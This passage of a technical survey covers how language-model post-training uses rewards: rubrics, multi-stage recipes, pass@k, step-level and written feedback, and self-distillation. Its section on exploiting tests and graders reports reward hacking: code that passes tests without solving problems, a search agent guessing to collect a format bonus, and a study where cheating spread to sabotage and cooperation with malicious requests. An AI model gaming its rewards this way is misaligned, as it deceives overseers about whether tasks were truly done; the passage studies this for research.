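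The second round of reinforcement learning also brought back learned reward models for general requests. One was trained on 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 had labelled for helpfulness, and the other on 106,000 responses marked safe or unsafe. The researchers used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training with them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. Arena-Hard scores rose by 17 points in this round. Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark, since DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness comparisons using Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

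### Rubrics

No program can check whether medical advice is complete and safe. A rubric breaks this kind of judgement into smaller questions, and a grader model, usually a general-purpose language model, answers each one. The grader applies the written criteria directly to each response during training, unlike in Constitutional AI.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list of $k$ criteria. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

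$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric reward with a single criterion. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three important criteria cover why only part of the deficit should be corrected, the calculation steps, and the patient's data. An optional criterion covers what the base deficit means, and the pitfall is failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast. The weights add up to 5.3.

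Suppose one response meets every criterion except the recommended dose, and another leaves out only the patient's data and the optional remark. Both lose 1.0 of the 5.3 points and score 0.81, though a doctor would probably not consider them equally good. The grader recorded which criteria each response failed, but summing the points discards that information, so GRPO gives the two responses the same advantage.

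The researchers also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. This version did best overall, but it hides even the trade-offs between criteria, because the grader weighs them internally.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini graded the responses. Compared with rewards from a grader that scored responses out of ten without a rubric, rubric rewards produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

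GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that larger gain may reflect its particular habits as a grader. The science test has fixed answers and avoids this problem. A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, separated the effects of the rubric from those of the reference answer:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
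| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer accounted for much of the improvement. A grader given only a reference answer did almost as well as one given a rubric written without a reference answer, although the paper describes the difference as significant. Rubrics written from reference answers did a few points better, and about as well as rubrics written by people.

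The weights mattered less than one would expect from the formula. The score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with the full rubric. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Small differences are uncertain, because what seems to be the same full-rubric method scored 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another.

Later work has mostly combined rubrics with answer checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than using either alone. Another study in the survey used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that checking only the final answer would miss.

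Chang and colleagues use rubrics to train a model to follow instructions. Instead of a weighted sum, they give a positive reward only if the response meets every criterion, so that good style cannot make up for breaking a rule. This discards even more information than a weighted sum, since a response that fails one criterion out of six gets the same reward as one that fails all six. When they also included optional criteria, for a total of about ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive responses aimed at covering as many criteria as possible. With only necessary criteria, its final responses became shorter during training.

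### A complete recipe from 2026

The same report by Chang and colleagues describes how these rewards are combined to train one model. Training starts with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, and runs in eight stages, each continuing from the last. The final column gives one of the benchmarks that each stage was meant to improve.

| Stage | What determines the reward | Before → after |
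|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No reward; imitation of 9 million examples | – |
| Reasoning | Matching answers and puzzle checkers | Science questions (GPQA), 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding | Passing all the selected tests | LiveCodeBench, 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Meeting every rubric criterion | Multi-challenge, 31.1 → 55.8 |
| General tool use | Final state of a database | Retail service (Tau2), 74.0 → 83.8 |
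| Coding agent | Passing the task's tests | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 38.8 → 40.2 |
| Search agent | A model's grade against a known answer | BrowseComp, 34.2 → 37.2 |
| RLHF | A learned reward model with a length penalty | Creative writing (Arena-Hard), 38.6 → 53.0 |

This recipe still broadly follows InstructGPT's order, training the model first to imitate example responses and then on a single score per response. But the imitation stage, SFT, now has a much larger role. InstructGPT learned from about 13,000 example responses, while this recipe uses 9 million examples from public datasets, many of them written by other models. Before any reinforcement learning, the model trained this way outperformed the developer's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on four of five tests.

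Chang and colleagues trained first on the rewards that are hardest to exploit, so that the policy would spend less time training against unreliable ones. Instruction following came early, even though a model graded it, because the policy could already follow most of the instructions, which left little room for exploitation. The coefficient of the KL penalty was 0 for reasoning and for most of the coding stage, where the checks were most reliable.

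The RLHF stage comes last and uses no new human judgements. Its reward comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The 75,815 prompts come from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic collected in 2022, but the workers' choices in that data are not used in training. When the researchers tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward model could not score them consistently, and the policy got worse at science and at following instructions.

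Responses had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong responses, but only when the reward model's score was positive. This condition is questionable because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary. The stage still raised the win rate on difficult open-ended requests from 83.1% to 89.1%, as judged by a language model. In creative writing, the finished model remained behind the developer's own version, at 53.0% to 60.3%.

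This is one company's recipe, and the researchers do not claim that its order is the best. They tested few alternatives and did not follow any one set of benchmarks through all eight stages. They cite DeepSeek-V4 (2026) for a different approach, in which developers train separate specialist models and then combine them into one. The RLHF stage was also meant to make responses harmless, but none of the listed benchmarks measures harmlessness.

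Chang and colleagues complain that most developers report post-training in the style of a system card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks at release), with too little detail for others to reproduce it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for example, named several reward signals but not their weights. Without such details, outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial assistant's behaviour comes from checks, rubrics or human preferences.

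### New abilities or more reliable ones

OpenAI had argued in 2022 that InstructGPT's training mostly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. The same question arose about RLVR. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

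One study found that trained models did better than the original models when given few attempts per problem, but that the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew. It concluded that training mainly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 21% to 47.5%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only 50%. Training has made the model more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can no longer solve a problem that it used to solve occasionally.

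The coding stage of Rufus-Air has a milder version of this pattern. It raised single-attempt accuracy by 7.3 points but the chance of success in eight attempts by only 2.3 points.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim by controlling how often a model succeeded before training. The two tasks were producing an exact film quotation and solving a single AIME problem whose answer is 117. It compared a yes-or-no reward with one that gave partial credit, for text close to the quotation in the first task and for reaching any of five steps in the solution in the second.

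| Model and task | Before | Yes-or-no reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | nearly 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model, trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Models that never succeeded at the start did not improve with a yes-or-no reward, because they had no successes to reinforce. Partial credit helped greatly when success was rare. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, and that a detailed, accurate reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never showed.

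The evidence for that last step is weaker than the figures suggest. A model that solves the AIME problem 3.92% of the time has over a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it already had the ability. In the only tabulated test of partial credit that started at 0% success, the rate stayed at 0%, although the model learned to reach more intermediate steps. The researchers also built the partial credit from a known solution to a single problem, which can't be done for problems nobody has solved. They report that some of the trained model's solutions combined steps in new ways, so training may have done more than repeat existing answers.

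A gain on a benchmark does not always show that the reward was useful. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards improved Qwen models at mathematics. Clay and colleagues reproduced this with 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts, scores barely rose on one mathematics test and fell on another. For OLMo 3, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts reduced accuracy on school-level problems from 86% to about 32%. Their explanation is that the narrow training strengthened whatever each model already tended to write, which was right more often for Qwen.

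Rewarding a policy with a simple check seems to improve what it already does occasionally, and the policy must first succeed by chance. The difference between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less in practice, because a user who asks only once is unlikely to notice that the model could solve the problem 1% of the time before training.

### Exploiting tests and graders

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Checking answers directly makes this harder than using a learned reward model does, but rarely makes it impossible. Tests cover only some cases, so a program can pass them without solving the general problem. Wen and colleagues' coding model had learned to write such programs in 2024. A response can also earn credit under a rubric for mentioning a topic without dealing with it properly.

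The search agent in Rufus-Air learned to exploit an early version of its reward, which gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format so the grader could find it. The agent collected the bonus by guessing without searching. The researchers removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool uses before giving any positive reward. They acknowledge that the agent could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so they check transcripts for this.

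Such behaviour may also affect what a model does elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious requests.

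When the researchers changed the prompt to describe cheating as acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely failed to appear. The reward for a successful cheat was the same in both cases, so what the model learned from it depended on whether the prompt treated cheating as a violation or a permitted part of the task. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the study does not measure how often ordinary training leads to the wider misbehaviour.

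## Feedback that a single score discards, 2020 to 2026

Like the graders that apply rubrics, OpenAI's labelers in 2020 and 2022 recorded more than training used.

### Judgements left out of the loss

The labelers who compared Reddit summaries also rated their confidence and edited some summaries, but the reward model learned only from which summary they preferred. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that labelers could write summaries, edit the model's, or explain their preferences, and that this feedback could train better reward models and policies. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues likewise suggested using edits and written critiques, and added that comparisons might not be the most efficient kind of feedback.

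The InstructGPT paper lists 11 yes-or-no fields that labelers filled in about a response, such as whether it invented content, met the constraints in the instruction or gave harmful advice. It is less clear whether they did this only during evaluation or also for training responses. The main text introduces the fields as part of evaluation, but the appendix has screenshots of the interface that all labelers used, and these show boxes to tick for each response before the labeler ranks the set. They have no box for invented content or for constraints, and the researchers changed the fields during the project. Labelers therefore probably recorded some faults in the training responses that the loss did not use, though not necessarily all 11 kinds.

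### One false sentence in 300 tokens

Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge in 12 sentences of 25 tokens each. All are true except the sixth, which gives the wrong opening year. Information theory provides a rough measure, in bits, of how much information different kinds of feedback could give the model about this answer. One bit is the information in a yes or no when both were equally likely beforehand.

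| Feedback | Most it conveys here | What the learner still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The other answer is better | 1 bit | What was wrong, where, and whether the other answer was right |
| The answer fails | 1 bit | What was wrong and where |
| The answer gets 4 out of 7 | 2.8 bits | What was wrong and where |
| The sixth sentence is false | 3.6 bits | Which part is false, and the right year |
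| The bridge opened in 1932, not 1923 | 10.2 bits | Nothing about this mistake |

The fourth row assumes that the learner knows one of the 12 sentences is false and considers each equally likely to be the false one, so the label conveys $\log_2 12$ bits. The last row adds $\log_2 100$ bits for picking one year out of 100.

A real comparison usually conveys less than 1 bit. In 2020, labelers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time. At that rate, if both summaries are equally likely to be the better one, a label conveys only 0.22 bits about what the researchers would have chosen. If one answer has a 95% chance of being preferred and the reward model already predicts this, the label conveys 0.29 bits on average.

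### How a value function divides a final score

PPO's value function estimates the reward still to come, and a drop in the estimate marks the tokens that seem to have made the answer worse. Suppose there is no KL penalty, the estimate is 0.9 before a mistake in the sixth sentence, and the final score is 0.5. If the value function detects the mistake, its estimate falls to 0.5 during that sentence and stays there.

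The setting $\lambda$ controls how much a fall in the estimate lowers the advantage of earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, only the tokens where the estimate falls get a negative advantage. At $\lambda = 1$, all the tokens in the first five sentences get −0.4 as well, although those sentences were true.

If the network doesn't lower its estimate at the false sentence, the estimate stays at 0.9 until the score arrives at the end, 150 tokens later. At $\lambda = 1$, all 300 tokens then get an advantage of −0.4. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the false sentence gets an advantage close to zero, because the surprise at the end is multiplied by $0.95^{150}$, or 0.05%. Most of the negative advantage goes to the last few sentences, which were true.

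These estimates are noisy because the value function learns from the same final scores that it has to divide. Training usually supplies only one completion for any particular opening, and its score also depends on everything the policy wrote after that opening. If scores for the same opening vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 100 completions to estimate their average with a standard error of 0.05. The network compensates by generalising from similar openings. But an opening with "1923" is very similar to one with "1932", and a network that has not learned which year is right will probably score them similarly. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, so it may have missed errors that a larger network would have caught.

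Under GRPO, which has no value function, all 12 sentences about the bridge would share the blame equally.

### Labels on sentences and steps

One way to locate mistakes is to ask people where they are. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark the faults in long answers to questions. They trained one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive passages, another for factual errors in each sentence, and a third for missing information in the answer as a whole. Before the KL penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

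$$r_t = \sum_{k} w_k\, R_k(x, y, j_k)$$

where the sum covers every reward model $k$ whose segment $j_k$ ends at that token, and $w_k$ is its weight. In the bridge example, the penalty for the false sentence would arrive at token 150 instead of token 300. Even with a value function that missed the mistake and $\lambda$ at 0.95, the first token of that sentence would get 29% of the penalty.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of timing by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity detector in two ways. Scoring only the finished text reduced average maximum toxicity from the original model's 0.192 to 0.130, while scoring the change in toxicity after each sentence reduced it to 0.081. This is good evidence for more frequent rewards, though toxicity is easier to score sentence by sentence than a quality such as how well an argument is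 built.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) trained a process reward model on labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions. Labelers marked each step as right, wrong or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution scores 0.90 if every step has a 99% probability of being correct, but 0.09 if one step's probability falls to 10%.

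The researchers then had a fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and picked the one with the highest score. This solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the step labels from that of the data. A smaller experiment that controlled for this also favoured step labels. The researchers did not train the model that wrote the solutions in either experiment, and choosing among finished solutions still required a single score for each, which the step labels made more accurate.

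### Training on written feedback

A written correction can also include the right answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used such corrections to improve summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-3 wrote a summary, a person described how to improve it, and the model wrote several revisions. The researchers picked the revision that best followed the feedback and fine-tuned the model to write it from the post alone.

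With about 5,000 pieces of feedback, the fine-tuned model's summaries beat human-written ones a little under a third of the time. When a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries, the rate rose to about half. Combining written feedback and comparisons worked better than using either alone. The fine-tuning loss covered only the revised text, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, so the feedback affected training only through the revision.

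Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combined revisions with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a judge criticises the answer, and the model tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second but hardly the first, which is the only one that most users see. The researchers therefore trained the model to give the revised answer straight away. With $x_0$ for the original question and $y_1$ for the revision, the update is

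$$A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0), \qquad A(y_1) = R(x_0, y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_0, y_0^i)$$

The second term is the average reward of the $N$ first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are. GRPO would compare the revisions with each other and give each one an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from a very successful critique. Comparing them with the first attempts instead gives each revision an advantage of 0.75.

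Even with written critiques, this update multiplies the log probability of a whole answer by a single number. The critique only helps produce a better answer to learn from. Song and colleagues treat fine-tuning on successful revisions, the method Scheurer and colleagues used, as the case where $A$ is 1 for a good revision and 0 for a bad one. This method did less well in Song and colleagues' tests because the model learned nothing from bad revisions.

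Their other method trains the model on the usual reward and also to predict the words of the critique, so a comment about a wrong year produces a different update from one about tone. Both methods outperformed ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

Hübotter and colleagues turn written feedback into a separate signal for every token, without a value function or a revised answer. Their algorithm, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), uses one model in two roles, as a student that sees only the question and as a teacher that also sees the feedback:

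1. The student writes several answers to a question, and the environment checks them. For a program, the check might return an error message and the input that caused it.
2. For each failed answer, the system builds a longer prompt for the teacher. It contains the question and a successful answer from the same group, or the error message if no answer succeeded.
3. The system places the student's original answer after this prompt, and the teacher computes a probability for each possible next token at every position. The teacher does not write anything.
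4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position, while holding the teacher's fixed for that update.

The loss adds up the KL divergence between student and teacher over positions. With $f$ for the feedback, this amounts to a policy gradient in which each candidate token $\hat{y}_t$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(\hat{y}_t) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

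In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range ending at `n + 1`, which includes n, and the user replies, "Don't include n." Suppose, with invented probabilities, that after `n` the student gives the plus sign 90% and a closing bracket 8%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 90%. The plus sign then has an advantage of −2.9 and the bracket 2.4. A token has an advantage of 0 if the student and teacher give it the same probability, as they might for `return`. The update therefore lowers the probability of the plus sign, where the mistake begins, and raises that of the bracket, even though the student never wrote it.

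Rereading an answer takes much less compute than writing a new one, so the method needs only slightly more compute than GRPO. The teacher needs to change more slowly than the student. When the teacher copied the student after every update, accuracy on programming peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Keeping the original model as the teacher gave 48.8%, and letting the teacher drift slightly from it gave 50.6%.

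The main test used 131 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a well-tuned version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result using a quarter as many generated answers. Training and testing seem to have used the same problems, with half of the test cases visible during training. The figures therefore measure how well each method learned to solve these problems and give little evidence about new ones.

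The researchers also tried tasks with no written feedback, where the teacher could see only a successful answer from the same group. These are the best accuracies within five hours of training:

| Task | GRPO, Qwen3 | SDPO, Qwen3 | GRPO, Olmo 3 | SDPO, Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
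| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO scored 3.3 points higher than GRPO on average, but most of that lead came from chemistry with Olmo 3. Across the other nine results, its average lead was 1.0 point. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo 3.

The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative or misleading feedback could leave the model with nothing useful to learn.

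### When the feedback gives away the solution

SDPO's answers were, on average, less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times, kept returning to the same points over 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues consider the reasoning in the shorter answers more efficient.

On mathematics, shorter answers came with lower accuracy. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on competition problems. GRPO raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO lowered it by about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions, including the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the drop smaller, but the model still did worse than before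 training.

Kim and colleagues gave the model 100 problems that it sometimes solved and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 of these words. With the full solution in the prompt, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 of these words. A student that imitates a teacher with access to the solution learns to write as though it already knew the solution, so it is less likely to stop and notice a mistake.

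To test whether the style itself was harmful, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help and, separately, on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. The first set lowered its AIME accuracy from 54.8% to 51.0%, and the second lowered it to 20.2%. A check of the final answer would have given both sets the same reward, because every answer was correct.

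The researchers attribute the different results in chemistry to a narrower range of tasks. A model can often do without the doubts and second attempts when test questions resemble the training questions, but it needs them on unfamiliar problems. More informative feedback can make training worse because the student learns from answers shaped by information it won't have when it works alone.

The form of the feedback also matters. A complete reference solution may differ from the student's answer in approach or wording, so the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's even at correct steps. This spreads the signal over the whole answer instead of concentrating it on the mistake. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) compared reference solutions with critiques that follow the student's own answer step by step. Self-distillation from the critiques outperformed both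 GRPO and self-distillation from a reference solution on all of the paper's aggregate accuracy measures.

### The reward model's internal representations

A reward model computes thousands of numbers for a response before its last layer reduces them to one. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use these numbers to adjust the scores within a group of responses. If the vectors for responses $i$ and $j$ are $z_i$ and $z_j$, their similarity is

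$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The method then looks for new scores that stay close to the original ones and differ little between similar responses. The solution is

$$\tilde{r} = (I + \lambda L)^{-1} r$$

where $r$ holds the original scores and $\lambda$ controls the amount of smoothing. The matrix $L$ has $-K_{ij}$ off the diagonal, with diagonal entries that make each row add up to 0.

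Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0. The top two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the last. With $\lambda$ at 1, the new scores are 1.68, 1.32 and 0. Under GRPO, the middle response's advantage rises from 0 to 0.45 and the top one's falls from 1.22 to 0.94. Because the reward model represents the top two as nearly the same, the method treats much of the difference between their scores as noise.

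When used with GRPO, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate from 36.3% to 42.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges responses to open-ended requests. Llama-3-8B improved less, from 34.9% to 37.6%. In Li and colleagues' control experiments, moving all scores towards the group average had almost no effect, and measuring similarity by the scores alone gave roughly GRPO's results. Assigning the vectors to the wrong responses did worse than GRPO. The vectors therefore contain information that the final score leaves out.

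The new scores are still one number per response, and the method collects no new judgements. Smoothing could also hide a small but important error. If two answers about the bridge differ only in the year, their vectors might be very similar, and the method would bring their scores closer together even if the reward model had correctly separated them.

### Whether the score is the bottleneck

Hübotter and colleagues argue that the main limitation is the information lost in a scalar reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself. One reply is that a policy receives many scores, which together can provide information that a single score omits. Suppose a model writes many answers about the bridge, including each of the 12 sentences with a probability of one half, and an answer fails only if it includes the false one. The chance that a given true sentence appears in exactly the answers that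 fail, out of ten, is 1 in 1,024, so ten scores would usually identify the false sentence. A policy gradient uses the same pattern, since the true sentences appear equally often in passing and failing answers and their updates average out, while the false one always lowers the score.

In real answers, a false sentence may always follow the same true one, and then no number of scores can show which of the two is false. Scores also cannot supply the right year if the policy never writes it. But R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics from one total reward per response, so a single score can be enough when samples are plentiful and the policy sometimes succeeds.

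The results on science questions also complicate the argument, because SDPO had the same yes-or-no rewards as GRPO there and used them to choose which answers to show the teacher. The environment gave it no extra information, so its gains must have come from better use of the successful answers. On the programming problems, accuracy after 60 steps was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful answers alone, and 48.3% with both.

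In a further experiment, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages across the tokens of each programming answer, so that every token got the same number, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did less well than full SDPO. A single number can therefore work better when it draws on more information, and giving each token its own number improves results further.

The case for written feedback is strongest when every attempt fails. The researchers took nine programming problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained on each problem separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. With SDPO, the model could learn from error messages before its first success. The sample is small and includes only problems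 that at least one of the three methods eventually solved.

Programs produce error messages automatically, but people have to write critiques of essays and advice. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether their method would help with open-ended writing. Song and colleagues did test creative writing, but with critiques from an automatic judge, so their results do not show whether a labeler's time is better spent explaining faults or choosing between answers.
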